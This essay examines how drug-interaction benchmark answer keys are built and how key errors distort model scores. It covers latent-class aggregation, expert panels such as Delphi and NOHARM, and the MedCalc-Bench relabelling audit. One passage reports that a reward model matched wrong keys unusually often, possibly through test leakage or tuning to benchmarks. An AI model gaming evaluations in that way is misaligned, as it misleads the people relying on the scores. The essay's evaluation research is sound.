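### What the model takes for granted

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that swapping the two true labels and adjusting the error rates to match leaves the model's predicted answers unchanged. The model therefore cannot distinguish mostly accurate references from mostly wrong ones unless someone specifies that at least one reference is better than chance.

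It also assumes that a true label exists. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) add in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the true class should be "meaningful and well-defined". That is questionable for "major", which the BNF, Micromedex and Drugs.com define differently or don't use. The model would still produce a hidden grade for every pair, but that grade would have no published definition.

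Pullin and colleagues note that on small datasets, the standard algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If it estimates source B's false-alarm rate as 0, a single "yes" from B gives an interaction a probability of 1, no matter how many other sources disagree. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption about each rater, roughly equivalent to eight imaginary ratings of which 60% were correct.

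Before combining references, benchmark makers have to decide how much evidence counts as a yes. In *Improving Detection of Arrhythmia Drug-Drug Interactions in Pharmacovigilance Data*, the share of drug pairs that counted as interactions fell from 44% to 3% as the evidence threshold rose. Replacing the 0.2 above with 0.44 or 0.03, and keeping everything else the same, would change the 13% to 33% or 2%, respectively.

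### What copied errors do

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is known, one source's answer doesn't help predict another's. B and C can still agree often because both are usually right, but they can't make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce.

Suppose A answers no while B and C answer yes, with the same error rates as before. The correct probability depends on how C reached its answer.

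| How C arrives at its answer | Probability of a real interaction |
|---|---|
| Independently of B | 81% |
| Copies B, but catches half of B's false alarms | 45% |
| Copies B every time | 29% |

Dawid–Skene always uses the first row. If C is a copy, the model rates an interaction as probable when the evidence is against it. A third source that also copied B would raise the model's figure to 98%, while the correct figure would stay at 29%.

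Step 2 can make matters worse when two sources share mistakes, because the model tends to rate both as accurate and the source that disagrees with them as inaccurate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which gave correlated results in people with the disease. The model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivities of the correlated tests (the median error was 9 percentage points) and underestimated the specificities of the other two.

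Drug references can share mistakes without copying each other's entries, because their editors read the same drug labels and case reports. If a case report attributes a bleed to a drug interaction when it had another cause, three references that cite the report are relying on a single observation. Some references also draw on others, as Drugs.com reportedly does on Micromedex.

A difficult drug pair can lead editors to the same error even if they read different material. Chew and colleagues describe a later model called GLAD, which adds a difficulty score for each item. Dawid–Skene has no such score, so when every source makes the same error on a hard item, it counts that error as several independent confirmations.

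The references' low agreement rules out wholesale copying, but editors with different policies on what to list and how to grade it can still rely on the same flawed report. A shared source matters most for the pairs on which the references agree, because the model assigns those pairs the highest confidence.

### When more experts add evidence

The case for counting votes goes back to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, are each right more than half the time, and err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and almost certain to be right with enough of them. If references erred independently and were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time with three references and 94% with five.

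Secret ballots don't guarantee the independence this requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because shared evidence affects them all. Two editors who have never met will both be wrong if they trust the same misleading study.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share one body of evidence and are independent only in how they interpret it. Adding jurors corrects for individual misreadings but not for misleading evidence, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the literature were misleading for 10% of drug pairs, and each reference interpreted it correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote of three references would be right 82%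 of the time, and adding more references could never raise that above 90%.

Holding fixed the evidence that everyone saw makes the theorem's independence premise more plausible, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it undermines the other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. For drug pairs with misleading evidence, the references are probably wrong more often than right, in which case adding references makes the majority less accurate.

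The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked the same question from a layperson's side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers someone who can't judge a dispute directly and wonders whether to side with the larger group. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. On Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

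A blind follower agrees with X whether or not X is right, so the ratio is 1 and the follower adds no evidence, however accurate X is. The same holds for someone who follows X 80% of the time, if the 80% doesn't depend on whether X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. That can happen because Y investigated separately, or because Y examined X's reasons and would have rejected bad ones. In the middle row of the table above, an example of the second case, C's check doubles the odds, whereas an independent "yes" from C would multiply them by ten.

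Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. A drug reference whose editors reviewed the original studies could therefore deserve more weight than two that repeat a drug label.

*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples supporting it are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey also objects, arguing that an opinion that depends on another can still count, because the person who relied on the other opinion may have checked the answer, or at least checked that its source was reliable.

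In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett accepts Lackey's examples but not the conclusion. Barnett holds that a second opinion adds nothing if anyone could have predicted it with certainty from the first. Suppose a student copies a neighbor's exam answer. Their agreement adds nothing if the student never changes a copied answer, but it counts if the student checked the answer and would have changed a wrong one, because then the agreement wasn't certain.

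Barnett's account also applies to people who never communicate. In one example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it walks, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. Their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. Drug references are similar if their editors apply one rule, such as flagging every drug that blocks P-glycoprotein, to the same laboratory finding. Their agreement would be evidence that the editors applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule predicts harm.

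A more practical objection is that nobody can trace every expert's sources. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume experts are independent and count how many hold each view. That might be reasonable for unfamiliar experts. But drug references are known to draw on shared literature, so benchmark makers can't justify assuming independence by claiming ignorance.

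### Detecting and modeling dependence

The usual checks are poor at showing which sources are dependent. Okkaoglu and colleagues fitted the independence model to about 473,000 simulated datasets, then used a standard plot to look for pairs of tests that agreed more or less often than the model predicted. The plot identified the truly dependent pair 12.1% of the time and wrongly pointed to the two independent tests 64.9% of the time.

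With three references and a yes-or-no question, no data are left to check how well the Dawid–Skene model fits. Three references can give eight patterns of answers, and so seven independent proportions. The model needs all seven to estimate its seven unknowns, which are the share of interacting pairs and two error rates for each reference. A fourth reference would leave six degrees of freedom for checking the fit, but only on pairs that all four cover.

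In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. Four of the five tests in their simulations resembled blood tests that tend to err together, while the fifth resembled a laboratory culture, which works differently and errs independently. Benchmark makers lack an independent test like this, since the nearest equivalent for drug interactions would be data on patient outcomes, and few drug pairs have good data.

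The same simulations show the risk of treating one source as the truth. The culture detected only about 65% of infections, and when the researchers' model assumed it was perfect, the other tests appeared to raise far more false alarms than they did. Similarly, an answer key based on a single reference would mark an AI model wrong for correctly flagging an interaction that the reference has missed.

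Most of the recent work comes from AI evaluation, where developers often use several language models as judges. The judges learned from similar data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which assuming independence produces the wrong label with near certainty, even when each judge's accuracy is known exactly. The paper also proves that this problem can persist as the number of judges grows without limit. In its construction, each judge is better than chance, but sometimes nearly all of them err together, and a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

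The proposed model adds a term for every two judges that measures how strongly they tend to agree beyond what the true label explains. If that tendency is the same for true and false labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote that gives redundant judges less weight. If it differs, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other. References may well need this second rule, because a widely read case report can make them all list a pair, while nothing comparable makes them all leave one out. With six language models as judges, the new method did better than the classical ones on three real datasets.

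Some recent work still assumes conditional independence. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) makes this assumption when it examines the probabilities that models such as Dawid–Skene produce. It also studies what happens as the number of annotators goes to infinity, whereas benchmark makers have a handful of references.

### Using the models on drug references

No published study seems to fit Dawid–Skene or a similar model to drug interaction references. The closest, *Determining antenatal medicine exposures in South African women*, combined women's own reports with clinicians' records and a third set of records to estimate which medicines about 970 women took. Its model estimated the sensitivity of self-report for antibiotics at 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to almost 100%. The model fitted the data well, but with only three yes-or-no sources, a good fit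 is weak evidence that the model is correct.

A model of interaction references would probably be no more precise. With three severity grades and three references, it would have 20 unknowns, and the anticoagulant study has only 107 pairs that all three references rate. The full tables have thousands more pairs, but to use them, researchers would have to decide what a missing entry means.

Benchmark makers could avoid the independence assumption by measuring error rates directly instead of inferring them from agreement. They would need a sample of drug pairs with trustworthy answers from outside the references, such as those of a panel of pharmacists who review the original evidence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that once a source's error rates are known, its overall results can be corrected even if the sources aren't independent. For example, if a reference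 with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 flags half of all pairs, the true share of interactions is (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 20%.

That correction gives the share of pairs in a group that interact, but it doesn't show whether any one pair does. It can also fail if error rates vary between kinds of drugs. A reference might be accurate for anticoagulants but inaccurate for cancer drugs, so the sample would have to include enough pairs of each kind.

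## Settling disputed answers with expert panels

A panel of experts, unlike a voting rule or a statistical model, can read the studies behind a disputed rating. After reading the volunteer trial and the bleeding studies for dabigatran with atorvastatin, most pharmacists would probably rate the interaction "minor". Apixaban with diclofenac is harder to rate, because the answer also depends on how much bleeding risk is acceptable. Panels can combine their members' opinions into one answer in several ways, some of which hide how much the members disagreed.

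### How panels reach an answer

In the method that takes the least expert time, two experts answer each question independently. If they agree, their answer goes into the key, and if they don't, a third expert decides. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 200,000 mammogram readings labeled this way. Most questions need only two experts, but the third never sees a question on which the first two made the same mistake. On a question with three possible grades, such as the severity of the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac, the third could also pick a grade that neither of the others chose.

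In an open discussion, the members talk until they can all accept one answer. A pharmacist who knows that a journal has retracted a study can tell the others, and two members who use "major" in different senses may notice the difference. But senior or persistent members can sway the rest, and the answer key contains the same answer whether everyone agreed from the start or half the panel gave in.

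The Delphi method avoids some of that pressure. Members rate each question privately, a coordinator shows them how the group answered, and they rate it again. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, seven senior clinical pharmacists rated 88 drug pairs that appeared at least twice in a German database of intensive care reports. They reached consensus on 52 pairs in the first round and 82 by the end of the second, leaving six unresolved.

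The second round therefore settled 30 of the 36 disputed pairs. The pharmacists may have reconsidered the evidence, or they may have moved toward the group's answer because they had just seen it. The final count would be the same either way, but asking members to give a reason for each changed rating would help distinguish the two explanations.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method doesn't require consensus. Each expert rates an action for a particular kind of patient on a scale from 1 to 9, according to whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean the action is appropriate, 1 to 3 that it is inappropriate, and 4 to 6 that its value is uncertain. In the standard procedure, the experts rate privately, meet to discuss the results, and rate again.

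A middle rating of "uncertain" is useful for drug interactions. A panel could rate diclofenac tablets as inappropriate for a patient on apixaban who has had an ulcer, and a short course of diclofenac gel as uncertain for a healthier patient on apixaban. It would not have to decide whether the interaction between the two drugs is "major" in general.

### How NOHARM built its answer key

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues adapted the RAND/UCLA scale for a benchmark of medical advice, including prescribing. They revised the benchmark in 2026. Its cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 such consultations and picked 149 candidates. After specialists reviewed these, 100 entered the benchmark, ten in each of ten specialties.

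For each case, the key needed a list of actions a doctor might take. Eight language models produced 17,278 actions, both good and bad, and merging the duplicates left 4,249. For a simple urinary infection, the list might include ordering a urine test, prescribing a standard antibiotic and prescribing opioids for pain. A useful action that none of the eight models produced would probably be missing from the key, so no model could lose points for omitting it.

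Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The distance from the middle of the scale determines how harmful a mistake is.

| Rating | Meaning | Mistake | Harm | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Omitting it | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Omitting it | Moderate | 8 |
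| 7 | Appropriate | Omitting it | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

The rule is stricter for severe harm, which requires all three physicians to rate a mistake as severe. Otherwise the mistake drops one tier. If two physicians give an action a 9 and the third gives it an 8, omitting it counts as moderate harm, and the omission's weight falls from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable under them, so the 24 is not an expert estimate of how much worse severe harm is.

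The main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. The weaker of two sample answers was to continue with a slower infusion and preventive medication, while the stronger was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist.

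Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so the other 63% of cases must contain no action whose omission all three physicians considered severe. Since most severe errors are omissions, the worst system's 24.6% is better compared with 37% than with 100%.

### What the physicians agreed on

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure is high partly because of how the researchers selected cases and defined concordance.

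A case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it independently approved both the case and its recommendations. For 61% of cases, approval required minor changes to the recommendations or extra details about the patient. Some of the 49 candidates left out may have been good, because each specialty needed only ten cases. But the rule tends to remove cases where one specialist would avoid a drug combination and another would monitor it. The benchmark's 1,000 variants of the original cases don't reintroduce this disagreement, because the specialists chose variations that left the recommendations unchanged.

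Concordance is also a looser standard than it sounds. Three ratings are concordant if they lie within three neighboring points, so 7, 8 and 9 qualify, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. Three physicians who agreed that every action was appropriate but picked 7, 8 or 9 at random would always be concordant. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but not that they agreed on how harmful a mistake would be.

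A stricter and more informative measure is how often all three ratings were within one point of each other. This was true for 84% of the actions. Random picks from 7, 8 and 9 would meet this standard only 56% of the time, so the physicians agreed on severity to some extent.

The 95.5% excludes actions in the uncertain range, which experts are especially likely to dispute. A model loses little on these actions whatever it recommends. This is fair, but it means NOHARM can't show how well a model handles decisions the experts were unsure about.

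The unanimity rule probably makes the severe-harm rates too low. Suppose each physician independently gives a truly severe mistake the most extreme rating 80% of the time. All three physicians would give that rating to 51% of such mistakes, and all five on a larger panel would give it to 33%. Adding experts would lower a model's severe-harm rate even if its advice stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues have a good reason for the rule. Judgments of severe harm are noisy, and with a weight of 24, one overcautious physician could change the scores a lot. They also acknowledge that harm ratings are subjective and that theirs reflect practice at academic medical centers. They warn against reading the rates as how often actual patients would be hurt. Their appeal to the high agreement between the grading program and physicians (kappa above 0.8) is less convincing, because that kappa measures whether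 the program recognizes an action in a model's answer, not whether the action deserves its rating.

Practicing doctors also lost points under this key. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but even then scored below many AI systems working alone. Part of the gap could reflect a difference in purpose, since many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a doctor answering a specific question may not see as part of the job.

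### Panels on drug interactions

Several panels have tried to agree on a short list of dangerous drug combinations. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014), a summary on a US government patient safety website, attributes their slow progress to disagreement between clinicians and system designers and to worries about liability. In 2010 the US government's health technology office commissioned a new attempt, which produced the list of 15 high-priority interactions that Fung and colleagues later compared with three commercial tables.

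Phansalkar and colleagues first worked out how to judge a drug interaction. At least three reviewers read each relevant article, and one of them resolved any differences. A panel then discussed the results in conference calls and on an online forum. The panel considered five criteria most important: severity, probability, what the interaction requires of the clinician, the patient's characteristics and the supporting evidence. Five of the panel's fifteen members represented companies that sell interaction data, including First DataBank and Cerner Multum.

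According to *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, the experts who drew up the list also considered how existing commercial products rated each candidate. Because the list partly reflects such tables, the commercial tables' almost complete coverage of it is weaker evidence than it would be if the experts had judged the combinations without seeing any existing ratings.

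Some of the 15 entries name whole groups of drugs, so together they expand to 360 pairs involving 86 drugs. A benchmark that used every pair would have 360 questions but only 15 panel decisions behind them, so one bad decision could put dozens of errors into the answer key. One entry covers drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm in a particular way. Somogyi-Végh and colleagues did not analyze all of its combinations, because the high-risk drugs available in Hungary could by themselves form 210.

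Somogyi-Végh and colleagues also describe two other expert lists. One names 25 important interactions between drugs that community pharmacies dispense. The other names seven interactions, and all seven are also on the government's list, which suggests that experts can agree about the most dangerous combinations. The pharmacy list was made for a different setting than the government's list of 15, which was meant for any electronic health record, so their different lengths are not evidence that panels are unreliable.

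For disputed pairs, it would help to agree first on how to weigh the evidence. *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence* (Scheife, Hines and colleagues, 2015) describes how fifteen experts, including editors of drug references and representatives of the US Food and Drug Administration, tried to do this. The group met online for about a year and twice in person. They wrote answers to three questions, revised them to address members' concerns and asked professional societies for comments.

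The group recommended establishing that an interaction exists before judging whether it matters to patients. For the first step they devised DRIVE, an instrument that sorts the evidence into a few simple categories. It includes an existing ten-question scale for case reports, which covers whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and whether something else could explain it.

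Two of the recommendations would directly affect an answer key. First, a reference need not always follow a drug's official label, even for a contraindication, because some labels conflict with the evidence. Second, a warning should cover a whole class of drugs only if the evidence, or sound reasoning from it, applies to the whole class. For example, the antifungals itraconazole and ketoconazole raise exposure to the sedative triazolam 27-fold and 22-fold, but fluconazole, in the same class, raises it only 4.4-fold.

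Scheife and colleagues proposed testing DRIVE on the 15 high-priority interactions, and suggested earlier studies as a source of pairs on which references disagree. The disputed pairs would be the better test, since almost any sensible method should identify the well-known interactions. The group also expected a good instrument to agree generally with other rating systems, unless there was reason to expect a difference. This is a weak requirement for a method of settling disputes, because such a method has to contradict at least one side.

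DRIVE also has no criteria for clinical relevance, meaning whether an interaction is harmful enough to need attention. This leaves most of the disagreement unresolved, because references conflict mostly about risk, as the Swiss comparison by Coumau and colleagues showed. Panel members using DRIVE could agree that apixaban and diclofenac interact and still give three different severity ratings.

### When a clinician disagrees with the rules

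Expert panels can also write general rules for software to apply to patient records. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) checked how often an experienced clinician agreed with such rules. They were testing whether a language model could find prescribing problems in patient records from northwest England.

The researchers first tried to build an answer key from the records alone. Patients' prescriptions should have changed more often after medication reviews that doctors coded as recommending stopping a drug than after those coded as recommending no change. But the rates of change within three months were almost identical, at 30.8% and 30.2%. The researchers therefore asked one clinician with expertise in medication safety to review 277 patients.

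These included 73 patients whom the software had flagged under eight prescribing safety indicators, rules for spotting likely prescribing errors. The clinician agreed that the flagged problem needed action in 51 cases (70%).

| Indicator | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with a peptic ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | 6 of 6 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | 7 of 9 |
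| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7 of 10 |
| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 5 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without liver tests | 5 of 10 |

Agreement was complete for two combinations that doctors should nearly always avoid, and lower where the right decision depends more on the patient. This pattern makes sense, although the numbers for each indicator are small. In 20 of the 22 cases of disagreement, the clinician found a different problem that needed attention. The rules were therefore good for finding patients who needed a review, but less good for identifying what was wrong.

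The 30% disagreement rate isn't necessarily the indicators' error rate. Only one clinician did the review, so nobody can tell whether a disagreement was a considered judgment or a slip. The software also flagged anyone who had met an indicator's criteria for at least 14 days since 2020, so some of the problems may have been over by the time of the review.

Normand and colleagues found another problem with their own answer key. The clinician saw the model's answer while reviewing each patient, and agreed with it 95.7% of the time about whether the patient needed any intervention. But the model often changed its answer when rerun. It cleared patients it had originally cleared only 63% of the time. The researchers used such rates to estimate that a rerun would match the clinician in 87.8% of cases.

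If the clinician had judged independently of the model's answer, the first run should have matched no better than a rerun. The gap of about 8 percentage points suggests that the clinician was inclined to accept whatever answer the model gave. Normand and colleagues accepted this risk because few clinicians had access to the data and reviewing all 277 patients with several blinded experts would have taken too long. A panel with more time should record its own answers before seeing a model's.

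### Whether another panel would agree

A common objection to adjudication is that it produces a single answer without resolving the disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues argue that if two doctors disagree and a third decides, the third doctor's answer is "simply another expert's opinion". The vote was two to one, and a different third doctor might have reversed it. Phansalkar and colleagues' panel similarly noted that experts within one institution often disagree about which interactions are critical, depending on their expertise and role.

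An analysis of chest X-rays provides some evidence of how often a new expert would agree with a panel. Elangovan and colleagues used 500 X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for nine conditions, and compared the majority's answers with those of three other radiologists. When the five had been unanimous, the other three matched their answer 95% of the time on average. When the five had split three to two, the other three matched the majority only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

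A larger panel helps less with close questions than one might expect. If two panels whose members answer independently decide the same yes-or-no question by majority vote, the chance that they agree depends on how experts in general would split on it.

| Experts who favor the more common answer | Two single adjudicators agree | Two panels of three agree | Two panels of nine agree |
|---|---|---|---|
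| 60% | 52% | 54% | 61% |
| 80% | 68% | 81% | 96% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | Over 99% |

A panel of nine experts is much better than a single expert when 80% of the profession would give the same answer. When only 60% would, two panels of nine still disagree on about four questions in ten. Benchmark makers are most likely to need a panel for questions that divide the profession this closely.

The objection is weaker when the adjudicator has better evidence than the people who disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues assume that the correct answer is whatever most experts would choose. That is reasonable for a judgment about how much bleeding risk to accept, but whether dabigatran builds up in the blood when a patient adds atorvastatin is a question of fact. On that question, the opinion of a pharmacist who has read the trial deserves more weight than a single vote. Two panels that read the same studies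 should therefore agree more often about whether drugs interact than about what to do.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several expert answers for each question and reporting models' results separately for questions with high and low agreement. Panels can allow this by publishing every member's first rating along with the final answer. A second panel could also rate a sample of the same questions. For NOHARM, three new physicians could rate a random tenth of the actions, which would take about 1,275 ratings. The results would show how often a new panel reverses a recommendation and how many of the unanimous "severe" ratings it repeats.

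## How wrong and disputed answer keys change scores and rankings

Some errors will remain in an answer key however carefully its makers settle disputes. The effect of these errors on a ranking depends heavily on whether the models make the same mistakes as the key. Random errors lower every model's score but usually leave the best model ranked first. If a model shares the key's errors, however, it can rank above a better one.

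### Random errors

Suppose a benchmark asks yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs interact. A model's true accuracy is *a*, and the answer key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, scattered at random. The model scores a point when it and the key are both right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also scores when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same answer. This has probability (1 − a)e, so:

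observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 0.68 + 0.03 = 71%.

| True accuracy | Score if 5% of the key is wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% | 58% |
| 85% | 81.5% | 71% | 57% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

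If a fraction e of the key is wrong, the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a five-point lead becomes three points when 20% of the key is wrong. The better model is still expected to score higher as long as less than half of the key is wrong. But a smaller gap is easier to miss by chance, so the benchmark would need about 2.8 times as many questions to separate these two models as reliably as a perfect key would.

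Errors in the answer key can lower other metrics much more than accuracy. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drug pairs really interact, and the key is wrong on a random 5% of all pairs. The key then lists 140 interactions, made up of 95 real ones and 45 pairs that don't interact. A perfect model flags the 100 real interactions and matches 95 of the key's 140, so its measured sensitivity is 68% even though it missed no real interactions.

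If the error rate is known, reversing the formula gives the true accuracy: a = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e). In practice the error rate is an estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If experts check 100 random questions and find that the key is wrong on 20, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. For a model that scores 74%, the corrected accuracy would then range from 83% to an impossible 107%.

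### Errors that the model shares with the key

The formula assumes that the model is no likelier to be wrong where the key is wrong. Without that assumption, the score depends on the overlap. If *m* is the model's true error rate and *b* is the share of questions on which both are wrong, then:

observed accuracy = 1 − m − e + 2b

Suppose the 85% model errs only where the key errs. The key is wrong on 20% of the questions, and the model gives the same wrong answer on 15% of all questions. It scores 95%, losing points only on the 5% where it is right and the key is wrong.

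| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, errors unrelated to the key's | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 85% accurate, errs only where the key errs | 80% | 15% | 95% |

The worse model now leads by 21 points. This is the extreme case, but even a small overlap between the worse model's mistakes and the questions with wrong keys can change the ranking. By chance, 20% of its mistakes would fall on those questions. If 30% do, the two models tie.

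Training on the same reference as the key could easily produce that much overlap. If a key copies Micromedex and a model was trained on Micromedex's entries, the model's answer will match the key's mistaken advice against combining dabigatran with atorvastatin. That answer earns a point, while a model that learned from the clinical studies and answers "minor" is marked wrong. A test-writer usually can't rule this out, because developers of closed models don't disclose their training data. Free references such as Drugs.com are probably a greater risk than subscription products, since their pages are on the open web.

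In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models normally match the key more often than weaker ones, so when they match it less often on a question, the key is probably wrong. A panel of language models checked the 200 most suspicious questions and judged that 95% had a wrong key.

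Six of the 114 were reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the questions with wrong keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, and the benchmarks came from the same pool of sources. The test questions may have leaked into its training data, or the developers may have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the models' answers alone can't show which.

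They also found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared in later benchmarks that reused its answers. If several drug benchmarks copied one reference, a model that made the same mistakes as the reference would score well on all of them, and the consistent scores would look like independent evidence that the model was right.

This way of finding errors can fail for drug interactions because it relies on the strongest models being right. If those models had all learned from Drugs.com, it would flag entries in a Micromedex answer key wherever the two references differ, regardless of which was correct.

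### The MedCalc-Bench audit

The most detailed audit of a medical answer key concerns MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical scores, such as bleeding risk, from patient notes. It has 11,100 questions, 1,047 of them in the test set, and covers 55 calculations. The labeling was partly automated. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculations, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and scripts calculated the score. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

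Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked these labels in three stages in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, and tested newer models against them in 2026. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each test label five times, with access to the facts behind it. For 279 labels (26.6%), at least four of the five reviews found a clinically significant error.

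In the second stage, the same model used web search and a code tool to recalculate every answer without seeing the original label. It could also reply that the note didn't contain enough information. The researchers accepted a new label if at least four of five attempts agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was very close. This produced 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were judgments that no valid answer was possible. Together, these two groups make up 27.3% of the test set. The true share may be higher, because the 160 questions without a confident new label are probably harder than average.

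Some of the errors were obvious on review. In one note, GPT-4 apparently mistook the hemoglobin value for albumin, a different blood protein, and entered an albumin level no living patient could have. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one component of the scale twice. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

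In the third stage, three physicians recalculated 50 of the most contentious answers, one physician per question, without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physician's answer on 37 questions (74%), and the original labels matched it on 10 (20%).

The researchers then graded four frontier models from February 2026 on the 887 questions. Under the original labels, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%. The researchers estimate that these scores understate frontier models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. The scores were low largely because the original and new labels match on only 601 of the 887 questions. A model that matched every new label exactly would score about 68% under the original ones.

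The new labels may inflate the models' scores somewhat. If the physicians' 74% agreement held for all 286 changed labels, about 74 would be wrong, or 8% of the 887. The frontier models had the same kinds of tools as Gemini, so they may have repeated some of its misreadings and gained points for them. Even if this raised their scores by a few points, most of the gap would remain.

Wrong labels can also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching recalculated ones.

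| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |
| 887 questions with new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 points |
| Three other medical test sets | | | About 1 point |

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The 13.5-point gain comes from the questions on which the two sets of labels disagreed most, and it amounts to about seven questions out of 50. Its published confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to reflect how much the result could change with a different set of 50 questions. The 8.7-point gain is based on many more questions, but the second copy had learned from labels made by the same process as the test key, so it could have learned that process's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. The gain of about one point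 on other test sets avoids both problems, though it measures how well the training carried over to different questions.

### What a review of disputed answers misses

The physicians' results, 20% for the original labels and 74% for the new ones, cover only questions that the researchers had picked for a large disagreement, so they don't measure the accuracy of either full set of labels. On the 601 questions where the old and new labels match, neither can be more accurate than the other by more than the 5% tolerance. If all 601 matching labels are correct, and the 50 picked questions are typical of the 286 whose labels changed, the original labels are right on about 74% of the 887 questions and the new ones on about 92%.

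Even those figures are rough. Because the researchers favored the largest disagreements, the 50 probably make the original labels look worse than they are across all 286. But nobody checked a random sample of the 601 matching labels, and some of those are presumably wrong too, since GPT-4 and Gemini could have made the same mistake.

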